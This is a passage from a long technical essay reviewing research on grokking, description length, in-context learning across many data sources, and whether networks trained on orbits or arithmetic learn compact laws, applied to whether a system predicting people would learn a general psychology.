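Parameter norm is only a rough substitute for description length. Varma mentioned a 1993 paper, by Geoffrey Hinton as he recalled, that connects the two by deriving the weight-decay penalty from the number of bits needed to communicate a network, assuming its parameters follow a bell curve. But a small number can take more digits to write down than a larger one, as 0.0314159 does compared with 3.

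According to *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), the information a parameter can hold depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. Weight decay limits the range, but a network can still store details in the least significant digits of its parameters.

They therefore measured compression more directly. They rounded each network's parameters and simplified its matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed file's size is an upper limit on the network's complexity, and it was 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression.

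In networks that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, complexity rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. Networks without regularization stayed complex and never generalized. The compression account predicts this. A lookup table removes all the uncertainty from the training data, but storing the table takes as many bits as it saves, so the total description is no shorter.

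The result has some weaknesses. DeMoss and colleagues used a regularizer that directly penalizes one form of complexity, along with weight decay and random noise in the parameters, so some of the fall in complexity is by design. When they used rounding alone, they could not see the rise and fall in networks trained on addition or subtraction with only weight decay. Whether the pattern is visible therefore depends partly on how good the compressor is.

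The networks also remained far from simple. A theorem bounds a network's error on new data by its training error plus a term for its complexity. None of the networks compressed well enough for this bound to be useful, even though they had learned the arithmetic. A network can evidently find a general mechanism without having a description nearly short enough for the theorem to certify, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a unified psychology from the shortest possible account of human behaviour.

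### Slow shrinking, and networks that grow

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, training with very weak weight decay has two phases. First the network fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. Then it drifts slowly through solutions that fit equally well, towards those with a smaller norm. The drift begins after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

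*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) likewise describes grokking as norm minimization among solutions with zero loss. For instance, a model with two weights might have to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. It multiplies the first number by u and the second by v, then adds the results. Any pair with u + v = 2 fits the example. If training first reaches u = 3 and v = −1, the model gets 1 + 1 right but outputs 1 for 2 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line u + v = 2 to u = 1 and v = 1, where the sum of their squares has fallen from 10 to its minimum of 2 and the model can add any two numbers.

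But suppose the true rule had been "double the first number". The example would look the same, and the same drift would lead to addition, which would be wrong. Weight decay leads to a small solution, but whether that solution is right depends on the task. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies a problem in which the solution with the smallest norm merely memorizes.

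Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem describes the path of training and doesn't guarantee any improvement on new data. It also excludes classification tasks in which a network can separate the training examples perfectly, because without weight decay the parameters would then grow without limit. Varma and colleagues trained their networks on such tasks, so the theorem supports the same intuition but doesn't cover their experiments.

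Other networks have grokked while their parameters were growing. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives an example in modular arithmetic without weight decay. It attributes this to the network first fitting the data with its more or less random initial features and learning better ones later. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Golechha also found grokking with a rising weight norm on handwritten digits and film reviews, and concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it.

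Singh and colleagues also saw the norm rise in students trained with a teacher but without weight decay. They regard this as refuting the idea that weight decay drives the cleanup of memorized answers, but it would do so only if the teacher made no difference. The teacher made a large difference, since their networks did not grok within 15,000 iterations when they had neither a teacher nor weight decay.

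There is also decent evidence that the weight norm matters. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five networks of equal width and found that they generalized at similar parameter sizes, with a spread of about 15 per cent. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* held the norm at different fixed levels during training and concluded that it controls the delay before generalization. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay generalized but later lost the ability as its norm kept growing, whereas a little weight decay kept the network stable.

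Some of the conflict may come from adding up all the parameters. *A Tale of Two Circuits* describes networks in which a few neurons grew quickly and came to dominate the predictions, while the others slowly shrank. The total could rise or fall, depending on which change was larger.

A modest version of the compression account still holds. On any sensible measure, storing more unrelated answers takes more resources, so with enough data, a pressure to use fewer resources will favour a general mechanism over a lookup. Weight decay is one such pressure. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, which would explain why grokking is possible but slower without weight decay. However, a network's norm is not a reliable sign of whether it has found a general mechanism.

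A network may also never memorize its data, so the relative efficiency of the two solutions is not the only thing that matters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division and, separately, on random answers containing as much information. By their fitted formula, memorizing takes about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half of it. Small networks therefore often learned the rule before they could have memorized the data, even when they had room to memorize it, and showed no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. A system with limited capacity and a vast number of users might likewise skip the lookup stage and go straight to tricks, in which case the comparison with a lookup would hardly matter.

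### What it costs to describe N people

The comparison that does matter can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a system has to account for the recorded responses of N people, and the description lengths are:

- **Lookup:** 500N bits, because every person's responses need a separate record.
- **Tricks:** 200,000 + 300N bits. The first number is for stating the tricks, and the second covers what they leave unexplained about each person.
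- **Unified psychology:** 5,000,000 + 250N bits. The theory is much longer, but it leaves 50 bits fewer to record per person.

The totals, in millions of bits, are:

| Number of people | Lookup | Tricks | Unified psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 5.13 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 | 25.0 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500.0 | 300.2 | 255.0 |

The tricks take fewer total bits than the lookup above 1,000 people, because they need 200,000 bits to state but save 200 bits per person. The psychology takes fewer bits than the lookup above 20,000 people. It takes fewer than the tricks only above 96,000 people, because it needs 4,800,000 more bits to state and saves 50 more bits per person.

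At 50,000 people, a unified psychology takes much less capacity than memorization, but the patchwork takes less than either. Someone who compared only the first two would therefore wrongly expect the system to learn the unified psychology.

The crossover is very sensitive to the saving per person. If the psychology saves only 1 bit per person instead of 50, the crossover comes at 4.8 million people. If it saves nothing, there is no crossover, even with everyone on Earth in the data.

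The main difficulty in going from grokking to human psychology is that tricks already generalize across people. A lookup loses because it must add a full record for every new person, but a trick such as "people share posts that make their rivals look bad" takes no more bits to state for a billion people than for a thousand. The argument against lookups therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out tricks. That requires the further premise that a unified psychology predicts people better than the tricks do, by enough to offset its greater length.

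The tricks might not stop at 200,000 bits, because new groups of people may need new tricks. If every hundred people required another trick of 1,000 bits, the patchwork would grow by 10 bits per person. Above 480,000 people, a general psychology would then need fewer bits than the patchwork, even if it had no other advantage. A patchwork that keeps needing new tricks grows with the population, much like a lookup table with entries for groups instead of individuals.

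How many bits the general solution saves also depends on the data. Modeling Anna's beliefs takes extra bits, and it improves predictions enough to make up for them only when something breaks her usual pattern, as the hoax did. Data from a million people on ordinary days might therefore favor learning psychology less than data from a few thousand people in varied and awkward situations. Pure chance in people's responses doesn't affect the comparison, since it adds the same number of bits for every model.

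### The solutions in between

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation "relies on there being no circuits in between the two clusters", meaning memorizing circuits and general ones. They expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits that differ in learning speed and efficiency. A language model, for instance, needs spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and no single circuit accounts for all its success.

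Rohin Shah, who shares first authorship of that paper, had raised the same issue a year earlier in his reply to Pope, suggesting that arithmetic might offer "only two solutions". The commenter LawrenceC made a related objection to *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, the post with the thought experiment about astronomy, arguing that the experiments that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. He still thought they hinted at something more basic, that simple general solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to line up.

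Even addition has at least one solution between pure memorization and the general rule. A network can learn that a + b and b + a have the same answer and memorize the rest. Varma and colleagues mention this in a footnote and count it as memorization, since the difference doesn't affect their analysis. By the definitions used here, though, it is a trick, because it gives correct answers to some new examples without the network having learned how to add.

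In the discussion under Pope's post, Tom Lieberum shared accuracy curves from a network he had trained on modular addition. Shah noticed that accuracy on the withheld examples had reached almost 50 per cent by the time training accuracy reached 100. He would expect about that from a network that had learned only that the order of the numbers didn't matter. The rest of the improvement came later. This was one informal experiment, but it suggests that a network can go from a lookup table to a trick, such as ignoring order, and then to an algorithm.

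The trick was no obstacle in that case, perhaps because it got so many answers wrong that it left much room for improvement. Tricks for predicting people may leave much less room, or leave errors that look random.

The best reply on behalf of a unified psychology is that it could develop gradually, through the merging of circuits that Pope described and that Shah thought typical of most networks. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found gradual progress even in tasks where accuracy jumps. They studied a network's internal representations separately from the final layer, which turns them into answers. The representations improved slowly from early in training, but the final layer quickly fit the training examples and hid the improvement. They also examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and traced the delay to an unusual training set-up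 that had damaged the representations at the start. Sudden jumps may be rarer outside arithmetic than the literature on grokking suggests.

With people, a trick about returning favours and another about holding grudges might merge into a circuit that tracks how others have treated someone. That circuit might later merge with others into a fuller account of what people want and believe. In the invented example, suppose a partly unified model takes 1,000,000 + 290N bits. It takes fewer bits in total than the tricks above 80,000 people, and the full psychology takes fewer than the partial model above 100,000. Moving from the tricks to the partial model adds only 800,000 bits to the length of the theory, although moving from there to the full psychology still adds 4,000,000.

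The merging can also stop halfway. If the full psychology saved only 1 bit per person compared with the partial model, switching to it would not reduce the total number of bits until there were 4 million people in the data. Below that number, the system that needed the fewest bits would have a real but limited understanding of favours and grudges, and would still rely on tricks for much of the rest.

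## Experiments with many data sources: when networks stop memorizing each one

Research on in-context learning is a better guide to what a network would do with a stranger than the arithmetic experiments are. In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a pattern from its current input without changing its parameters. To study it, researchers set up a fixed collection of hidden sources, such as a few hundred loaded dice. For each training sequence, a computer picks one die, rolls it many times and shows the network the results one at a time. The network has to predict each roll from the ones before it, without being told which die was picked.

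Here a die stands for a person, and a sequence of rolls for part of that person's history. Researchers call each data source a task, so the number of dice is the task diversity. A network can use task retrieval, which means storing every die in its parameters, working out which ones the current rolls resemble, and predicting from those. Or it can learn from context, storing no dice and estimating the odds from the current rolls.

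Suppose the collection has only two dice, a fair one and one that lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. Ten rolls include four sixes. The loaded die is nearly four times as likely as the fair one to produce such rolls. Retrieval averages the two dice's odds, giving the loaded die nearly four times the weight, and so puts the chance of another six at 43 per cent. Learning from context uses only the counts from the rolls. If every set of odds was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each number's count, which gives (4 + 1)/(10 + 6), or 31 per cent.

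Retrieval works better than counting when the die comes from the collection. But a new die, which stands in for a person absent from the training data, might show a one on 70 of its first 100 rolls. Counting then puts the chance that the next roll is a one at 67 per cent. Retrieval can only mix the two stored dice, so its estimate never exceeds 17 per cent. Testing a network on new dice therefore shows which method it uses.

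Retrieval also needs less history than learning a new source from context. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculate in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that the number of observations needed to recognize one of D known sources grows only with the logarithm of D. When a network learns a new source with K possible outcomes from context, the avoidable part of the loss after t observations is about (K − 1)/(2t), so halving it takes twice as much history.

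Dice are only a loose match for people. A die's odds never change, and it doesn't respond to its situation. The researchers also draw the dice independently, so the dice share only the distribution they came from, whereas the argument about psychology depends on people sharing much more. The number of sources also isn't always a good measure of their variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) measures diversity by how many separate directions the tasks vary in. By that standard, a million people who differ only in how much they like football are less diverse than a thousand who differ in many ways.

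### Regression with a limited number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used sources that respond to situations. Each source is a list of eight weights. A sequence contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted using the source's weights, plus noise. The network sees the earlier examples and predicts the output for the next input. If the inputs described a post and the output was how much a user liked it, the weights would be that user's tastes.

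Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on collections of up to about a million such lists and compared their predictions with two ideal methods:

- **Retrieval** takes a weighted average of all the stored lists. Each list counts in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- **Ridge regression** ignores the stored lists and estimates the weights from the examples. With a single weight, the estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²), where x is the input and y the output. The σ² pulls the estimate towards zero while there are few examples.

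The best possible method is retrieval for tasks in the collection and ridge regression for new tasks, because the researchers drew all the weights from a bell curve.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like retrieval and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its behavior became more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

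This is odd, because retrieval would still have given a lower training loss. The network may not have trained for long enough, although with 32,768 tasks it had already trained on about 3,900 sequences from each. To test this, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and more like it when there were 32,768 or more. They place the task diversity threshold where the effect reverses.

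The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in a task doubled, a slow increase compared with how quickly the range of possible tasks grows. If the same holds for people, a population that takes twice as many numbers to describe would need about twice as many members before a network stopped memorizing each one. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also hurt performance. Making a small network wider or deeper raised the threshold.

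### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. They describe a network's predictions as a mixture of the memorizing solution (retrieval) and the generalizing one (learning from context), and give the odds between the two as:

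log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

N is the amount of training. The loss advantage is how much better the memorizing solution fits the training data. The complexity penalty depends on how much longer the memorizing solution's description is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated description lengths by compressing the code and data for each solution. They fitted γ, α and a third number, which sets how strongly complexity counts, to part of the results in each setting. The formula predicted transformers' behaviour on dice-like urns, regression and classification very closely, including in runs they had not used for fitting.

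Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network learns the short general method. As N grows, the better fit from memorizing each source counts for more, and the network switches to memorizing once this advantage outweighs the penalty. Adding sources makes the memorized solution longer and usually reduces its advantage, so the switch happens later. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to advantage would quadruple the N at which the network switches.

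This is the reverse of grokking, since these networks go from a general rule to stored sources. In arithmetic, both solutions got every training answer right, so they differed only in how compact they were. Here, storing information about the sources improves predictions about them. The same is true of a system trained on people, since facts about Anna help to predict what Anna will do. Pressure towards compact solutions may therefore produce a general method early in training that the system later loses.

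Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that a network trained on enough tasks stays general however long it trains. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, which they count as above the threshold, the network got closer to both solutions during training, but it approached the memorizing one faster. For example, if its distance from the general solution, ridge regression, falls from 5 to 4 while its distance from the memorizing solution falls from 8 to 6, the network has become more like ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues would say, but it has also moved relatively closer to memorizing.

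They expect such networks to memorize eventually, but this is an extrapolation. With a constant learning rate, some of their networks stalled before memorizing. In their formula, the switching time can approach infinity when there are so many sources that the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. The 512 tasks are also far fewer than the 16,384 at which Raventós and colleagues still saw movement towards retrieval, though the networks and training differed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model simple enough that researchers can calculate how it trains. The model's loss on test data rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

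### A race between circuits, and a limit on storage

The disagreement looks smaller if there are two thresholds, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) propose in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their data sources are Markov chains, each of which moves among ten states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. They trained a two-layer transformer on different numbers of chains and traced the circuits that formed.

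The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and predicts whatever tended to follow them. The memorizing circuit combines information from all the pairs of neighbouring states into a single summary that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns this summary into the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the summary from one chain's sequence while the network was reading another's, the network predicted as if it were reading the first chain. With people, this would be like replacing one user's profile with another's.

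With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without forming the general circuit. Memorizing takes longer as the number of chains grows, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the further training, so the threshold depends on how quickly each one develops. Near the threshold, the result depended on the network's random starting parameters. Of 64 networks that trained on the same 94 chains from different starting parameters, some formed the general circuit quickly and others never did.

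Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network memorized or learned the general circuit. Slowing only the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by labeling each sequence with the chain it came from, raised the threshold about tenfold. A recommendation system that receives an account number with every click gets similar help, so it may keep memorizing individual users at user counts where a system that sees only anonymous histories would have stopped.

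Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the network generalized first and memorized later. Memorization took longer as the number of chains approached 7,000, and Gibson and colleagues expect the network to stay general indefinitely above that number. They attribute this upper limit to the network's capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the delay grew, and a second method of extrapolation gave about 5,000.

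On this account, a network can keep drifting towards memorizing its sources for a very long time, as Wurgaft and colleagues found, but it never finishes if the number of sources exceeds some limit. A larger network would have a higher limit. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorized more, so enlarging a system without adding users could make it memorize those users better and rely less on a general method.

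### Both methods in one network

A network can memorize individual sources and also generalize across them. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), three common sources supplied 90 per cent of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones supplied the rest. This resembles a service with a few very active users and many occasional ones.

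At each point in a sequence, a transformer's internal state is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. Yan and colleagues found that the common sources occupied a few directions in this space. As the network processed more of a sequence, its state moved towards the point for the right source, and its position along the way closely matched the correct probabilities for the three sources. When there were many rare sources, the network handled new ones using directions nearly at right angles to those of the common sources.

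They then removed each set of directions in turn, a more precise version of the deletion test that Pope proposed. Without the directions for the common sources, context no longer helped with those sources in the dice and Markov chain experiments, and 84 per cent of its benefit disappeared in regression. New sources lost at most 13 per cent of the benefit. Removing a separate set of directions reduced the benefit by 85 to nearly 100 per cent for new sources and by at most 4 per cent for common ones. The researchers had picked this second set because removing it did the most harm on rare sources, so the small loss on common sources is more telling than the large loss on new ones, which is partly by design.

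A network could store detailed profiles of its regular users and use a separate, general method for everyone else. Someone who tested the network only on regular users might never see the general method, and removing the profiles would not remove that method.

Yan and colleagues also looked for retrieval in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas and measured how close its internal state was to each persona. The right persona's share of this closeness rose from a third to 0.95 as the statements accumulated. We would expect this result if a language model stored types of people and retrieved the matching one, but the measurement included only three types, and the researchers did not intervene on the internal directions that represented the personas to check whether the model relied on them.

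### Long histories and short ones

In most of these experiments, adding sources also leaves less data for each one. Yan and colleagues separated the two effects using Markov chains. With the rare chains' total share of the data fixed at 10 per cent, the network switched from retrieval to learning from context between 64 and 256 rare chains. When they instead let the total share grow, so that each rare chain kept the amount of data it had when there were 64, the network continued to use retrieval at every number they could test, up to 256. They concluded that scarce data per source, rather than the number of sources, drives the switch. Widening the network only delayed the switch.

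The result is clear for up to 256 rare chains, but that is a small number of sources. Giving each of 1,024 rare chains the same amount of data would have required 160 per cent of the training set. The closest possible run gave each chain half as much, and the network did switch away from memorizing each one. Even with data per chain held constant, the network was nearer to switching at 256 chains than at 64, so the number of sources may have some effect of its own.

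Theory supports the emphasis on data per source. Cagnetta and Christensen studied D sources with K outcomes each, and showed that a learner that makes the best use of its training data pays an avoidable loss of about

D(K − 1) / (2 × total observations)

for not yet knowing the sources exactly. Total observations divided by D is the number of observations per source, so this equals (K − 1)/2m, where m is the amount of training data on each one. The number of sources cancels out. With 32 outcomes, the loss is 0.05 if the network has seen 310 observations of each source, whether there are a hundred sources or a million. A million sources do need far more data in total, and a network large enough to hold them.

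The general method for these sources is a rule for turning counts into predictions. It has about K² numbers to learn, and data from every source helps the network learn them. The method therefore appears once there is enough data in total, while memorizing sources becomes useful only once there is enough data about each one. The transformers Cagnetta and Christensen trained closely matched both predictions, which used no numbers fitted to the results.

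This quantity differs from the critical dataset size in arithmetic because more examples of the same source increase the advantage of memorizing it, whereas more arithmetic examples always reduced the advantage of memorizing.

A network trained on a hundred million users with twenty clicks each should therefore learn a general method for reading short histories. If each user had ten years of activity instead, a big enough network would benefit from storing individual profiles. Most real services have both kinds of user, so their networks could learn both solutions, as in the experiment with common and rare sources.

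Learning from context leaves a loss of about (K − 1)/2t after t observations. This is the earlier formula with the current history in place of the training data. It suggests that a stored profile of Anna helps only if it draws on more of her past than the network is already reading. If the network can read her entire history each time, the profile adds very little.

Architecture also affects how well a network handles new tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simple attention networks trained on the same 24 tasks and 1.2 million sequences. One applied a fixed transformation to its inputs, and the other learned a transformation of its output. The first had slightly lower error on familiar tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but much higher error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354). A company choosing between such networks only by how well they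 predicted existing users would pick the one that predicts new users much worse.

### A general method without a theory of people

When these networks stop relying on stored sources, they count rolls, look up what followed the current state last time, or fit weights to a handful of examples. These methods also work on sources the network was not trained on. Counting is a general mechanism for a die, because there is nothing to learn about a die except its odds, but it would be only a trick for predicting people, because it ignores what they know. If Anna has shared seven of the last ten accusations against a politician, counting predicts that she will probably share the next one, even when she knows it is a hoax.

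A network can therefore stop memorizing individuals and perform well on people it has not seen without containing a model of psychology. The third step of the argument from grokking does not follow from the second, because the simpler alternative to storing separate records may be a good way of extrapolating from anyone's recent behaviour.

Gibson and colleagues' networks first predicted from how often each state occurred. With enough chains, they moved on to predicting from which state follows which, because that worked better. The researchers expect deeper networks to take further steps of this kind when the data contain longer patterns. Human histories contain such patterns, since someone may do a favour in October to repay one from March.

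Yan and colleagues trained a network on strings of brackets, one kind of data with long-range patterns, in which every closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. The network reached nearly the best possible loss, but its internal state kept track of the whole sequence of brackets so far instead of settling into a compact summary of the source. A running count of the open brackets would have been enough to tell which strings were valid.

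## Tests where a compact law exists: orbits and arithmetic

Unlike dice, planets follow a law that a network could miss. Newton's law of gravitation accounts for their orbits, but a network could also predict an orbit very well by extending the curve the planet has followed so far. Newton's law would have to replace a method that already works on new planets, whereas the general rule in clock arithmetic only had to replace a lookup table. This makes orbits much more like the problem of modeling people.

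### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network took the positions of the bodies at regular intervals as input and predicted their next positions. Its predictions were very accurate even for solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

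A lookup table can't do this, but either Kepler's geometry or Newton's mechanics could. To find out which the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of solution a learner tends to reach when the data allow several. The probe gives a trained network very few examples of a new task and tests how the network extends them. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on the state of its system, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that uses this state should extend what it learns about one history to others that lead to the same state.

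Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler world in which the probe is easier to follow. A walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and can step right, step left or stay put. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. The probe gives each square a random label, say 1 for square 2 and 0 for square 3, and fine-tunes the network (trains it briefly on the new task) with a few labelled histories. Suppose these include "right", labelled 1, and "right, right", labelled 0. For "right, right, left", a network that tracks the walker's square predicts 1, while one that only counts steps to the right predicts 0.

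A single right answer could be luck, so the researchers used 100 sets of random labels and calculated two scores, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for histories that end in the same state, and the second measures how well it separates histories that end in different states. Both are needed because a network that gave every history the same answer would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

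With five squares, the transformer's preferred next step was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. In the board game Othello, its preferred move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62. In many of their errors, the networks confused boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

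A network that only has to predict legal moves loses nothing by this. Similarly, a feed that only has to predict clicks could treat two different states of mind as the same. Anna might ignore a post because she doesn't believe it, or because she believes it but fears what her friends would think.

A network with a low score can still contain useful information about the state, though. On Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored no better than an untrained one that went straight to the new tasks. Yet it learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. Its training had evidently given it useful information about the board that the probe's scores missed.

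### Five laws of gravity

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the answers were simple functions of the state. The network generalized poorly from them, giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its star. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the numbers, on each of five random samples of the network's predictions. The search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search found Newton's law in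 all five samples when the predictions came from a very simple method that was given the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal rules instead of one universal law. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they all describe predictions from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search on inaccurate numbers may well return a different odd formula each time. The evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law is much stronger than the evidence that they followed five other laws.

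Learning Newton's law would also not have improved on predictions made with Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the tiny pull between planets, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws describe such an orbit perfectly, including the planet's changing speed. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a wrong law. But two bodies on their own also move in exact ellipses, so learning the force would not have improved the predictions in this test either.

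Even a perfect record may fail to identify a law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object on a circular orbit. Suppose the object circles at a distance of 1 and the force is either 1/r or 1/r². Both equal 1 at that distance, so both laws predict the same circle, and a longer recording doesn't help. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would help, because the force there is 1/2 under one law and 1/4 under the other. The orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated covered many distances, so they contained enough information to work out the law. Records of people on ordinary days may, like the circular orbit, cover too few conditions to do so.

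### Ellipses from long histories, forces from short ones

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to discover which symbols were neighbours, as with the numbers in clock arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues checked whether it had done so with a linear probe, which tries to estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. If the network's own map were that blurred, it couldn't measure distance well enough to apply a law that depends on it. But the network predicted positions so accurately that it may have had a better map than the probe could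 read, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form.

They trained new networks on plain coordinates instead of symbols, which caused a different problem. When a network fed its own predictions back in, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the best networks that used bins at every training set size.

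They still didn't settle on Newton's mechanics. When a network received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. When Liu and colleagues cut the window to two positions, the probes recovered 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force, but only about 90 per cent for the ellipse. Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

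The difference makes sense from the way motion works. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms give the planet's position if it coasted in a straight line. With only two positions, the most direct way to improve on that guess is to work out the acceleration, which comes from the sun's pull. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it without representing the pull, because the shape of the curve already reflects the pull's effects. The longer history also averages out noise, and Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer windows predicted more accurately. Selecting a network by accuracy would therefore have favored the one that fits ellipses.

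The ellipse is much better than a patchwork, since one procedure covers every planet. But it describes the path without its cause. If another star passed by and pulled the planet off course, a network that only continued the ellipse would keep predicting the old path. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the underlying mechanism would do well so far from its training data.

Ten years of Anna's activity could serve the same function as the hundred positions. Her beliefs and fears have shaped that record, so a network can continue the pattern without representing either, and predict her very well until something like the hoax happens. This suggests that a system with long user histories has less need for a model of psychology than one that must predict people from a little data about each.

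Shortening the histories may not work as well for people, though. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, every sun had the same mass, so two positions were enough. If the masses had varied, as they did in Vafa and colleagues' data, a network would have needed at least a third position to calculate how sharply the path was bending. People differ in far more than one hidden quantity, and Anna's last two clicks give very little information about any of them. A short window might stop a network from extending her habits, but it would also remove most of what the network needs to infer her beliefs.

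The evidence for the Newtonian network is also limited. A linear probe can read the force from the network's internal state, but this doesn't show that the network would use the force in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

Designers can also build part of the law in. A review, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), contrasts general sequence models with one that represents separate bodies and the forces between each pair, which let researchers recover Newton's law. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes training a network on orbits with the correct forces and energies as extra targets. The equivalent for people would be a network with built-in places for beliefs and desires. That might work, but designers would then have supplied part of the psychology. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) recovered the relation between an orbit's size and its frequency without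 physical labels, with an exponent of −1.4991 where the exact value is −1.5. This is another of Kepler's regularities, and it again leaves out the force.

### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Ordinary arithmetic has exact rules that are short enough to teach to children, and language models see many examples of it in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of individual parts of a model with that from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly full performance.

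The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron activated when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others activated when the first number was even, or when the answer had a particular remainder. Each rule adds a little support for the right answer. For example, "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding "has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" leaves only 158.

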